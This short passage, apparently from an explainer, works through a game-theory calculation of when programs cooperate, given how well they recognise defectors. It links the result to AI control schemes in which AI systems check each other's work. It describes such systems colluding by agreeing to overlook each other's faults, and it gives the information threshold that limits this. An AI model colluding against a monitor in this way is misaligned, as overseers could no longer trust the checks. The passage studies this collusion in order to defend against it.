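With perfect information, $t = 1$ and the limit on ε is still 2/3. If the program recognises only half of all defectors, the limit falls to 1/3. At ε = 0.1, it has to recognise at least 37% of them. Poor information and random cooperation both make defection safer, so the limit on ε is lower when the program has less information about its opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this partly because cooperation between programs can be undesirable. Some methods for controlling AI systems have them check or criticise each other's work. Such a method fails if the systems cooperate by agreeing to overlook each other's faults. Its designers would therefore want to limit what the systems know about each other, which in this simple calculation means keeping $t$ below 1/3.
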